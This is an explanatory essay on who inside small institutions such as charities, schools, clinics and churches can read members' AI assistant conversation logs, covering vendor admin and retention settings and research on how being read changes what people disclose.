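# Who should read AI conversation logs inside small institutions

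## What AI conversation logs hold and why small institutions are different

Many churches, schools, clinics and small employers now give their people an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Claude that answers typed questions in ordinary language. These programs usually store what people type, and someone at the institution can often open it. The institution has to decide who, if anyone, should have that access.

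In an invented case, a charity with fourteen staff pays for an AI assistant. The director set up and owns the account, and so can read what everyone types. The bookkeeper uses the assistant mostly for spreadsheets and letters to donors. One evening she asks it about a lump under her arm, and whether it can wait until after the audit. A week later she asks how to deal with a credit-card debt that her husband doesn't know about. Then she notices two hotel bills among the director's expenses, both from school-holiday weeks. She uploads them and asks whether this looks like fraud, and what tends to happen to people who report it.

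The director has some reason to care about all three. The lump could mean months of sick leave in an office with one bookkeeper. The debt belongs to the person who handles the charity's money, and a careful director might want to know about it. The hotel bills concern the director, who is also the only person able to read what the bookkeeper wrote about them. All of this could come out without anyone behaving badly, since the director might open the logs just to find out whether the subscription is worth its price.

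### What a log contains

A *conversation log* is the stored text of a person's messages to an AI system and its replies, with the time, the account and any attached files. The bookkeeper's log therefore includes copies of the hotel bills. *Metadata* means the facts about a conversation without its text, such as who had it, when, and for how long. The two can overlap because many assistants automatically title each conversation. A list of these titles looks like metadata, but a title like "Lump under arm, when to see a doctor" reveals most of what the text would.

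A *member* is anyone whose conversations the institution could read, whether employee, pupil, patient or congregant. A *reader* is anyone in the institution, or working for it, who can open the text of a member's conversations, even if they never do. The charity's director therefore became a reader on the afternoon of the purchase, as did any outside contractor who has the administrator's password.

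Employers have been able to read work email for decades, but conversations with an AI assistant can reveal more. People who write an email know that the recipient will have a copy, and they choose their words with that person in mind. A question to an assistant goes to no other person, so the usual reasons for tact are missing. Search history has no recipient either, but a search is only a few words long. An employee who searches for "lump under arm" could be worried about their own health or their mother's. In a conversation, the assistant asks how long the lump has been there and whether it hurts, the employee answers, and after ten minutes the log holds something close to a medical history.

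Real logs can be very long. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, collected the chat histories of 237 American adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The histories contained 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages, or about a hundred messages a session and nearly two thousand a person. People sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the sessions. An office assistant's logs are surely shorter and duller, since Character.AI attracts people who want company. But what people think they use a chatbot for is a poor guide to what ends up in the log, and that probably holds in an office too. Only 11.8% of the people surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet 51.0% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described the chatbot in their own words.

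Logs also contain things that nobody meant. If someone writes a furious resignation letter, asks for a calmer version and sends neither, both letters stay in the log. People try out accusations to see if they are plausible. They also write fiction. Zhang and colleagues found role-play with illicit or taboo scenarios in 30.7% of sessions, and a reader who opens one of those halfway through might mistake it for a confession. About half of any log is the assistant's text, including its guesses. If a bookkeeper asks about a lump and the assistant lists lymphoma among the possible causes, the word "lymphoma" appears in a file under the bookkeeper's name, even though it didn't come from a doctor.

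### How many people confide in chatbots

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February. Among employed adults, 38% use them for tasks at work. A fifth of all adults use them for medical advice and a tenth for emotional support. Young adults are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates.

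More people are asking AI about their health, partly for convenience and partly out of embarrassment. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of American adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 18% had turned to a chatbot for health information they were uncomfortable talking about. *1 in 5 Who Use AI for Health Cite Affordability and Access* (KFF, 2026) found that 16% of adults had turned to AI about mental health in the past year. People in distress seem to do this more. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for mental health support, including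 almost half of those in severe psychological distress.

The best figures on secrets come from Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national survey by a research centre at Elon University. It covers the 27% of adult internet users who had used AI in the past six months for some social, emotional or personal purpose. The centre calls them "companion users", a slightly loose label because the purposes include plain entertainment. Of this group, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people. That is at least roughly one in ten adult internet users, since the centre didn't ask anyone else the question. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a higher figure, with a third of all AI users telling chatbots things they keep from other people, but DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in the answer.

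Two more findings from the Elon survey are relevant to the bookkeeper. In the group, 26% had used AI to talk about problems in their work relationships, which must often mean problems with a boss. And while 73% agreed that they are open and honest when they chat with AI, only 31% had a lot of or complete trust that the conversations are private. So at least four in ten were candid without much trust in the privacy of their conversations.

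In their written answers, people often mentioned not feeling judged. One described AI as somewhere to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". That answer could support either side of the argument over whether institutions should read logs. Someone who read such messages might save a life, but the person confided in the AI because nobody else would see them.

Other evidence suggests that many people hold back sensitive information from chatbots. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine having conditions of varying sensitivity, such as anaemia or an eating disorder. People were less inclined to use a chatbot for the more sensitive conditions, and those who saw more risk in chatbots were less willing to share personal details. These are intentions in an imagined situation, and people may not act on them. Still, they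 fit with what Kikuchi and colleagues found among Americans who do use chatbots for health, 26% of whom would be uncomfortable sharing personal health information with one. A typical log probably contains mostly routine work, such as help with spreadsheets.

Estimates for teenagers are less certain because they depend so much on how the question is worded. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, in which 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The child-safety nonprofit Thorn used broader wording with ages 9 to 17 and found that 29% had sought guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic and 26% had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health (Vilcarino, 2026, *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics*). The highest figure, 42% for mental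 health support, comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools...*, but students were answering for themselves "or a friend", which raises the number. The share of teenagers who have used a chatbot for emotional support seems to be at least 12%, and the share who have asked about something they'd hate a teacher to read is likely much higher.

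The same survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology found that 31% of American high-school students had back-and-forth conversations with AI for personal reasons on a device, tool or piece of software that their school provided in the 2024–25 school year. This figure matters most to a school because it counts only personal conversations on school-provided technology. The adult figures above don't separate an employer's account from a personal one, and a cautious bookkeeper would use her own phone to ask about the lump.

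Suppose the charity's fourteen staff use chatbots for medical advice at the same rate as American adults, one in five, and independently of one another. The chance that none of them does so is 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 4%. Some of their questions will have gone to personal accounts, so the office log won't hold them all. But a director who opens everyone's conversations to check on the subscription may well find one.

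### What smallness changes

A *small institution* is one too small to have separate legal, security and personnel departments, so one person holds several of these roles. The definition sets no headcount limit. A charity of fourteen people qualifies, and a school with three hundred pupils and one office manager may too.

Suppose the bookkeeper worked for a company of ten thousand people and her manager wanted to read her conversations. The manager would typically have to ask the personnel department, a lawyer might review the request, and an administrator who had never met her would pull the file. Each of them would have to hear a reason and could refuse, though they can be careless, and large companies do read things they shouldn't. At the charity, the director is her boss, the system administrator and the person who investigates complaints, and is also the suspect in the matter of the hotel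 bills. The trustees could in principle ask questions, but they meet four times a year and don't have a login.

Removing names doesn't help much either. Four yes-or-no facts can distinguish sixteen people if each fact splits the group in half, so four are enough to identify anyone in an office of fourteen. Among ten thousand people, it would take fourteen such facts. A staff member can reveal four in one paragraph by mentioning that she has children, works part time, joined before the move and doesn't drive. In practice it takes fewer, because the office has only one bookkeeper and the director knows how she writes.

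Then the reader meets the member again. An analyst at a distant security firm reads about a lump and has forgotten it by Friday. The director sits across from the bookkeeper on Monday, knowing. The director may decide to do nothing at all about what was in the log and still give the big grant report to somebody else, out of kindness or caution, and she will never learn why. (If she suspects, she may start to write differently, which is a subject of its own.)

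A member who finds this intolerable may still find it hard to leave. The bookkeeper needs a reference from the director. The clinic may be the only one within an hour's drive, and the church may be the only one that holds services in a member's language. People put up with a lot from small institutions partly because there is often no alternative nearby.

Small institutions also have nobody on staff whose job is to know what to do. A reader who comes across suicidal thoughts has to judge how serious they are without training, perhaps at ten at night. Schools have more trained staff than most small institutions, but only one teacher in ten told the Center for Democracy & Technology that they had received training or information on how to respond if a student's AI use seemed to be harming the student.

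In a small institution, a reader who knows the member can tell a bad week from a dangerous one more easily than a stranger can, and can check on them in person. A director, for example, knows that the bookkeeper is joking about murdering the photocopier. Where there is no counsellor or personnel department, a colleague who happens to see something may be the only help available. But this closeness also makes the reading harder on the member.

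### What each institution can do to the person it reads

The same sentence in a log can cost a member very different things, depending on who reads it.

An employer can dismiss an employee, cut their hours, pass them over for promotion or write them a lukewarm reference. The last two rarely come with a stated reason, so the employee is unlikely to connect them with a conversation from months before. An employer can also use what it reads to help, by lightening someone's workload before they ask, though the employee might have preferred to raise it themselves.

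A school can punish a pupil, suspend or expel them, call the parents, or bring in child protection services or the police. Calling the parents may be the worst of these for a pupil who has asked a chatbot about being gay, or about a father who hits people, even though it sounds the mildest. Most pupils didn't choose their school, and the law generally requires them to attend one. But a school has a duty of care towards children that an employer doesn't have towards adults, and if it could have seen a child asking for help and didn't look, it will have to answer for that.

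A clinic's power over patients comes mainly from its records. What a clinician learns from a patient's conversation with the clinic's assistant can go into the medical record and be passed on to the next doctor. It can also change what the clinician is willing to prescribe. A patient who asks how many tablets would be too many might get help that evening, lose a prescription that was working, or both. A clinic can also drop a patient, and in many places a doctor who fears for someone's life can start the process of holding them in hospital against their will.

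A church can take away a congregant's role, such as teaching Sunday school. In some traditions it can also refuse communion or bring the matter before the elders. Most congregants don't rely on their church for a job or a prescription, and the main thing they risk is their standing among people they have known for decades. A pastor who reads about an affair in the logs preaches to both spouses on Sunday, and may feel bound to act on it out of real concern for them.

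In a small town these relationships overlap. A teacher at a parish school may work for the church, worship there and have two children at the school. If she asks the school's assistant how to leave her husband, her employer, her pastor and her children's school can all learn this through one reader, who may well be the priest.

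## Finding out who can already read the logs

Many small institutions don't know everyone who can read their AI conversation logs. The priest who set up a parish school's subscription, for example, may be able to open every conversation on it without realizing it. An institution should find out who can read the logs before it debates who ought to. Checking the settings usually takes about an hour.

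The exact name of the plan, which is on the invoice, matters more than the name of the product, because each maker sells several plans that look much the same to the person typing but give the institution very different powers. The next step is to identify the *workspace owner*, the account holder with the highest rights over an organisation's AI subscription. (Anthropic calls this the "Primary Owner", Google the "super administrator" and Microsoft the "Global Administrator".) In a small institution, this is often the person who entered the card details, and sometimes a volunteer who left two years ago.

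In some institutions, everyone shares one ordinary account instead of using a business subscription. This exposes people more than a business subscription would, because anyone with the password can read past conversations, which are listed beside the chat window. At the charity, thirteen colleagues could read about the bookkeeper's lump.

The owner can test most plans with a spare account. They sign in to it, type an odd sentence about something like a purple tractor, delete the conversation, and then look for the sentence as an administrator. This shows what a reader could find, and the owner doesn't have to open anyone's real conversations. Even without a special feature for reading logs, whoever runs the institution's email can often reset a member's password and sign in as that member, though the member would probably notice when the old password stopped working.

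### ChatGPT

A charity of fourteen people would probably buy ChatGPT Business. OpenAI's June 2026 FAQ, *ChatGPT Business*, describes it as a self-serve plan with a minimum of two standard seats. Each member has a separate chat history, and owners and administrators can't see private chats by default. Usage reports show information such as credits spent, but not the text of chats.

Owners of a ChatGPT Business workspace may now be able to export a member's conversations. OpenAI told customers in June, and again in August, that Business workspaces had no data export. In a newer version of the same help article, *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, OpenAI tells owners to open the Members page, click the menu beside a person's name and choose "Export data". It adds "if available", so owners have to check the menu to see whether they have the option. Members can't export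 their own conversations and have to ask the owner. If a director checked the rule in August and promised staff that nobody could export their chats, that may no longer be true.

Someone who joins a Business workspace can also merge their personal ChatGPT workspace into it. OpenAI then moves the personal data across and deletes the personal workspace, which can't be undone. A new employee who accepts the merge without thinking about it may let the workspace owner export their old private conversations. Signing up with a work email address carries a similar risk. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns that an organisation may later claim its email domain, and that its administrator may then gain access to accounts that people used to manage themselves.

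When a member deletes a chat, it disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. Files saved to the account's library remain after the chat is deleted, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If the bookkeeper deletes her conversation about the hotel bills, the bills may still be in her library. When a member leaves, a Business workspace keeps their chats indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. The owner inherits the former member's projects but can't see the conversations in them.

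ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the plans for larger organisations and for education, allow much wider access. Outside software can collect the text of members' messages through what OpenAI calls the Compliance Platform. Only a workspace owner can grant permission to collect this text, and ordinary administrators don't have that permission by default. Members can lock a chat with a PIN, but the PIN only works inside ChatGPT, and the platform still includes locked chats.

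OpenAI keeps these compliance logs for 30 days and describes them as immutable, so a message that a member deletes on the first day presumably stays in them for the rest of the month. An institution that wants a longer record has to download the logs continuously, and can then keep its copies as long as it likes. This requires software or someone who can write it, which deters some small institutions. Owners of these plans can also set a *retention period*, which is how long the system keeps logs before deleting them. Otherwise, OpenAI saves chats until the member deletes them. Edu members can export their own data only with a permission that is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace*.

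### Claude

On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, only the Primary Owner can export the organisation's conversations. According to Anthropic's *Export your organization's data*, the Primary Owner opens the organisation's settings, goes to "Data and privacy" and clicks "Export Data", then receives an email with a download link that works for 24 hours. The export covers the whole organisation, so a director collects everybody's conversations even when the question is about one person or the export is only for the purple tractor test. On Claude, it's better to run that test before anyone else joins, or to rely on Anthropic's documentation instead.

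Deletion protects members better here than on most plans. The export leaves out anything a member deleted before the Primary Owner started it, so if the bookkeeper deletes the conversation about the lump the same evening, it won't be in an export the next morning. Members can also export their own chats if an owner has allowed it, according to Anthropic's *Export your Claude data*.

Claude Enterprise adds a second route, the Compliance API, which lets other software fetch chats and files. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only the Primary Owner can turn it on, but other Owners can then create keys for their own organisation. A key works like a password for a program, and anyone who holds one with the right permission can read the chats, including an outside security company. Anthropic's activity feed shows who did what and when, but not the text of messages. To fetch the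 text, a key needs a separate permission, which is named in Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*. A key with that permission can also fetch transcripts of some sessions that ran on members' own machines.

By default, a request to the API for the list of chats returns every chat in the organisation, with its title, timestamps and the member's email address. After a member deletes a chat, the API still lists it with the time of deletion, but without the title or text, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects*. A reader could therefore learn that the bookkeeper deleted a chat at 9.40 on a Tuesday evening. If a program collects new chats every hour, the institution may also have saved a copy before the deletion.

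Claude Enterprise keeps conversations indefinitely unless an owner sets a retention period, which must be at least 30 days. Chats inside a project, a folder for related work, follow the project's retention period, not the one for chats. According to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*, an owner who sets a 30-day period for chats but none for projects will keep everything in the projects indefinitely.

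### Gemini

Whether an organisation can read its members' Gemini conversations depends mainly on whether its Google plan includes Vault, Google's tool for searching and preserving an organisation's data. An administrator picks an account and a range of dates, and Vault lists the matching prompts and replies with the conversation's title and the member's email address. According to Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app*, an export also includes anything from the same conversation within 12 hours before or after each match. The administrator first has to open a "matter", which is just a folder and doesn't limit what they can search.

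In May 2025, Google extended Vault searches of Gemini conversations to Education Fundamentals, making them available in every Workspace for Education edition (Google, 2025).

On 11 June 2026 Google (2026) also let administrators set retention rules for Gemini conversations and place them on *legal hold*, which keeps data for a dispute even if the user deletes it. When a member deletes a conversation under a rule or a hold, the member can no longer see it, but a Vault administrator can. If an administrator removes the member's Vault licence, for instance when the member leaves, the hold stops protecting the messages and Google may purge them, according to Google's *Place Gemini app messages on hold*.

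Five days later, Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026) announced settings that let members delete chats or start temporary ones, which don't appear in their history. Without Vault, Gemini deletes the data or doesn't log it at all. With Vault rules for Gemini, a temporary chat goes into the log like any other. The announcement describes the settings as on by default, but Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App* lists them as off by default for organisations that use Vault for Gemini, so an administrator should check the actual setting.

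By default, Google saves Gemini conversations for 18 months. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* also lists options to save them for 3 or 36 months or to turn history off. Even with history off, Google keeps each chat for up to 72 hours (Google, 2025).

All of this concerns the separate Gemini app. The June changes to Vault don't cover what people type into Gemini inside Gmail and Docs. In 2025 Google said it retained no prompts from features such as "Help me write". But Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings* now describes a history of past chats with Gemini in these apps, which an administrator can set to be deleted automatically after 90 days, or never. Administrators can also search records of when people used Gemini in these apps, through audit tools that Google (2025) offers to all Workspace customers.

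### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Google leaves Vault out of its cheaper business plans, but Microsoft includes a tool for searching Copilot conversations even in its cheapest one. According to Microsoft's guidance for small businesses, an organisation on Business Basic or Business Standard can search these conversations by keyword and export the results. Business Premium adds legal holds. If the charity uses Copilot, the director could search for "hotel" and find out what the bookkeeper asked.

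Microsoft stores a copy of each Copilot prompt and reply in a hidden folder in the member's mailbox. Nobody browses this folder directly, but administrators can search it with eDiscovery tools, which are software for finding electronic evidence. According to Microsoft, they can select one person's mailbox and retrieve all of its Copilot activity.

Deletion is slow. If the institution keeps messages for 30 days and a member deletes one after ten, the message moves to a second hidden folder, where eDiscovery can still find it until the 30 days are over and usually for some days after that. Microsoft says that even a rule that deletes everything after one day can take 16 days to finish. A legal hold stops deletion altogether.

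In one of Microsoft's main tools for monitoring AI use, a Global Administrator can see that a conversation took place but needs an additional role to open the prompts and replies, according to Microsoft's table of permissions. That's a real barrier in a company with a security department, but at the charity the Global Administrator is probably also the person who assigns roles, and can add the missing one in a few minutes.

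These tools belong to Purview, Microsoft's set of products for monitoring and protecting data. The full set used to be for large companies, but Microsoft now sells a version for organisations with up to 300 seats on Business Premium. It includes Insider Risk Management, which checks for signs that someone inside the organisation is leaking or stealing data. By default, Purview *pseudonymises* the people it flags, replacing their names with codes that someone authorised can turn back into names. Grace Taylor, for example, might appear as "AnonIS8-988".

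Microsoft (2026) announced on 8 May that analysts would be able to read a person's AI prompts and replies with pseudonyms switched on, as long as the messages were linked to a sign of risk. An analyst with permission can then reveal the person's name. The feature is on by default. Its preview began in May, and Microsoft (2026) marked it as launched on 16 June. Microsoft listed "No impact to users", but confirmed in the same notice that analysts will be able to view existing messages, which people typed before they could have heard of the change.

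The German technology news site heise was unimpressed by the promise to reveal identities while preserving privacy, and heise's *Microsoft Purview* compared it to a square circle. Its headline makes revealing names the news. By Microsoft's account, the new part is reading the text while the pseudonyms are on, and names were never far away. An administrator could already turn the pseudonyms off for everyone, past cases included, in the settings that Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* describes. Names also reappear when someone exports an alert to eDiscovery. (In an office of fourteen the text alone may give the person away.)

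### Tools that capture chats with any assistant

OpenAI advises people with a managed account to use a personal one for anything outside work. The workspace owner can't see those conversations, but the employer still might. Purview can also record what people type into other companies' assistants, if an administrator sets up a policy to collect it. Microsoft says that in its Edge browser, Purview captures prompts typed into AI sites the organisation doesn't manage, but not the replies. The add-on for small organisations also covers third-party AI, and Microsoft advertises real-time alerts with it. The employer may therefore be able to read what the bookkeeper types into her own ChatGPT account on the office laptop, even if what she types on her phone stays private.

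Several companies sell software that schools install in the browsers on pupils' devices, and some of it records what pupils type into a chatbot, whichever company made the chatbot. Nothing in the school's subscription to ChatGPT or Gemini will show this, so whoever does the check has to look at the list of installed extensions and the contract with the web-filtering company. Some of the companies that sell this software also employ people to read what it flags.

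Classroom chatbots such as SchoolAI and Khanmigo let teachers see pupils' conversations as an ordinary part of the lesson. Every teacher with a class on the system can therefore read logs, and a school that counts only its administrators will miss most of the people with access. The school should also ask who can see a class's conversations after the teacher leaves or the year ends.

### Whether members can tell

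Members get general warnings about administrators' access. When OpenAI sets up someone's managed account, it tells them what an administrator may be able to access, export and delete. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* tells members that the Primary Owner can request their conversations. When someone covered by Vault rules opens a temporary chat in Gemini, Google warns them that the activity "might still be visible" to administrators. Google's warning is the best placed of the three because it appears in Gemini itself.

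None of the four companies advertises an alert to the member when a reader opens or exports a chat. If the director exports the bookkeeper's conversations, the bookkeeper will probably see no sign of it, even if they were warned that someone might read them.

AI vendors log some of what readers do, but members can't see those logs. OpenAI records every request to its compliance system. Anthropic's audit logs, available to Enterprise owners, record changes to retention settings, and Microsoft keeps audit logs of its investigation tools. These come close to an *access log*, a record of which reader opened which conversation, when and why, but software can't determine the reason. In a small institution, the person who can open the audit log is usually the same reader whose activity it records.

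### The plans side by side

| Plan | Who can read | What, and by which route | What a member's deletion does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ordinary account | Everyone with the password | Everything, in the list of past chats | Removes the chat from everyone's view |
| ChatGPT Business | Workspace owner | One member's data, through "Export data" where it appears | Removes the chat from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions |
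| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Anyone with the message permission, which only an owner can grant | All messages, locked chats included, through the Compliance Platform | The same, but compliance logs last 30 days and downloaded copies last longer |
| Claude Team | Primary Owner | The whole organisation's conversations, by export | Keeps the chat out of later exports |
| Claude Enterprise | Primary Owner, and anyone with a key that can read text | The same export, or chats and files through the Compliance API | Removes the text, but the API still shows that a chat existed |
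| Google Workspace with Vault | Administrators with Vault rights | Gemini app chats, by account and date | Hides the chat from the member, while Vault keeps it under any rule or hold |
| Google Workspace without Vault | Nobody through Vault | No text search of the Gemini app | Deletes the data |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic or Standard, with Copilot | Anyone with eDiscovery rights | Copilot chats, by keyword | Moves the message to a hidden folder that stays searchable for days or longer |
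| Microsoft 365 Business Premium, with Copilot | The same people | The same search, plus legal holds | The same, but a hold keeps the message |
| Business Premium with the Purview add-on | Authorised analysts as well | Risk-linked prompts under pseudonyms, and other companies' assistants if a policy collects them | The same as Business Premium |

Small institutions choose a plan on price, or because their email already comes from Google or Microsoft. Few consider who will be able to read the logs, though the plan determines much of this. On Google's Business Standard, a charity's director can't search the text of staff conversations in the Gemini app unless the charity buys Vault separately. With Copilot on Microsoft's Business Standard, the same director can search everyone's conversations for a word. On Claude Team, the director can read either all conversations or none, and people who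 delete theirs promptly are fairly safe from having them read.

Upgrading a software plan can change who is able to read the logs. Google includes Vault in Business Plus, one step above Business Standard, and a charity might upgrade only because it has run out of storage. Google keeps Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, so the director could then probably search more than a year of questions that staff typed before anyone in the office could search them.

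## How being read changes what people write

Suppose the charity's director announces that management can read what staff type to the AI assistant. The bookkeeper, who has a lump and a secret debt, could respond in at least four ways. She could say less, perhaps by asking on behalf of "a friend". She could move her questions to a personal account. She could stop asking anyone, and put off seeing a doctor as well. Or she could stop doing something the charity has good reason to object to, such as pasting donors' addresses into a chat. The director couldn't tell from the logs which of these happened, because all four would reduce the sensitive material in them.

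An experiment could show how common each response is. An employer or school would tell a random half of its people that someone there may read their AI conversations, tell the other half that nobody will, and compare what they type over a few months. Nobody seems to have published one, in 2025, 2026 or earlier, with an employer, a teacher, a clinician or anyone else as the reader. (It would be awkward to run, since the two halves would talk at lunch.)

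In *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives instructors summaries of students' AI chats. They mention chilling effects on help-seeking as a reason to hide the full text, but they evaluated whether people found the summaries useful, trustworthy and acceptable, not whether students type less when an instructor can read their chats. Evidence on that has to come from research on related questions.

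### Saying less

The closest recent experiment tested how people behave when an evaluator can see how much they rely on AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images into categories. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A personnel specialist would then rate the workers, and the best could come back for double the pay. Almog told one random group that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the other group, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%).

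These workers did worse at the task because they were trying to impress the specialist, even though Almog had told them that the specialist would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time. Some also heard that Almog had vouched for their track record to the specialist, but this made no difference. Their fear of being judged for relying on AI may have been realistic. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked people down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

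Almog measured how people used advice, and nobody in the experiment had a secret to protect. But a conversation log shows a reader every basic question that someone has asked. A bookkeeper who forgets how to reconcile an account can ask a colleague without leaving a record, but if she asks the assistant, the question stays in the log. A director who reads the logs to see whether the subscription is worth its price may therefore discourage staff from asking such questions, which would make the subscription less useful.

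An older experiment, reported in *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), comes closer to testing whether people hold back secrets. An animated interviewer asked 239 people recruited through Craigslist about themselves, including how well they slept and what they were proud of. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and told the rest that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. People who believed in the colleague were more afraid of being judged, scoring 18.6 on average against 16.5 for the others, and they tried harder to make a good impression. One of them said afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

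The paper gives the effect on fear as 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 participants, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The scores come from questionnaires about how people felt. A journal article by Lucas and colleagues (2014), apparently on the same experiment, reports measures closer to behaviour. People who thought they were alone with a computer showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

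Gratch and colleagues also varied who really ran the interviewer. This had no effect on people's fear or their wish to impress, so they were reacting to what they believed about who ran it. If the director reads the logs secretly, staff will probably write as before until someone finds out.

Some newer studies seem to contradict this, but they compare a human conversation partner with a machine. A human partner can sympathise or write a prescription, while a director who opens the bookkeeper's log two weeks later does neither. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people shared more personal information with a chatbot when researchers led them to believe it was a person. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, nearly 1,200 people gave their highest disclosure scores to a human doctor, their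 lowest to an AI system alone, and scores in between to a doctor who used AI. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* found no significant difference between a medical chatbot and a human provider in its main comparison.

A promise of confidentiality seems to make people, or at least teenagers, more willing to disclose sensitive information. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford and colleagues, 1997) reports a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three Californian high schools. Each pupil listened to a recording of a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those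 who heard no mention of confidentiality. In an office of fourteen, that difference would be about one person.

The promise had a larger effect on whether pupils would go back to the doctor. Without a promise, 53% would return, compared with 62% after a promise of confidentiality with exceptions and 72% after a promise of complete confidentiality. Most institutions can honestly make only the promise with exceptions, which raised the share who would return by about half as much as the complete one.

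The result on disclosure is the less certain of the two. Ford and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, meaning that if the promises had no effect, a gap at least this big would occur by chance about one time in fifty. A simple comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.09. The pupils were also answering a questionnaire, just after hearing a tape of somebody else's appointment.

For *A Matter of Trust*, Kafka, Kothgassner and Felnhofer (2024) interviewed 11 patients aged 7 to 15 at a hospital clinic in Vienna. Several had discovered that a therapist had passed on something they said in confidence, usually because a parent repeated it to them, and some told their therapists less as a result. One patient with two therapists used this deliberately, telling the one who talked to the parents whatever the parents needed to hear and telling the other the rest.

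Eleven children are too few to show how common this is, but adults could easily do the same with an AI assistant. An employee who doesn't dare raise an impossible workload can complain about it to the assistant and hope that the director is reading. Once members know that someone reads their conversations, they may write some things for that person to see.

In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 58% of American students agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas because someone may be monitoring what they do online. But it's easy to agree with a statement someone else has written, and the survey couldn't compare these students with similar students who weren't monitored.

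Pupils seem to care which information a system uses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, asked 330 secondary pupils in China what information about them an AI maths tutor could use. Of these pupils, 74.5% would share the steps of their solutions, 73.0% their typical mistakes, 55.2% how long they had been stuck, and only 34.8% whether they were paying attention. The question was about sharing data with a machine, and teachers had invited the pupils to take part, so the answers may overstate their willingness to share. A teacher who reads a chat sees everything in it, and a pupil who is stuck on an equation may also type that they hate the class and haven't slept.

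### Moving to a personal account

Many employees already use AI outside their employer's view. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. More used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%), and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. KEYT's *Nearly 2 in 5 US workers have put company information* reports a July 2026 survey of 500 American workers, 38% of whom had entered work information into a personal AI account. A business-litigation firm, which stands to gain from employers' worries, commissioned that survey.

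People have many reasons to use a personal account even if nobody reads the office one. Their employer may provide no assistant, or a worse one. The surveys don't measure how many people switched to avoid being read. Switching is probably easy, though, since so many of the people surveyed already have a personal account.

A member who moves to a personal account loses little, because they still get an answer, but the institution may lose a lot. If the bookkeeper writes her donor letters there as well as her private questions, the donors' names end up in an account that the charity can't search, secure or delete. The director would then know less about how staff use AI than before the announcement.

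A personal account isn't always more private, either. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), one participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. If the bookkeeper and her husband share an account at home, her question about the credit card might be safer at the office. And a pupil whose only computer belongs to the school has no private alternative, so they have to let the school see the question or keep it to themselves.

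### Not seeking help

The third response is the most serious risk for a school or clinic, because someone who needs help may then get none. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin, which Reddy and colleagues reported in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002). If the clinic had to inform their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using all of its sexual health services, stop using some of them, or delay tests or treatment for HIV and other infections. That 59% includes both girls who would leave altogether and girls who would only delay a single test. It also reflects what the girls expected to do, and people often don't follow through.

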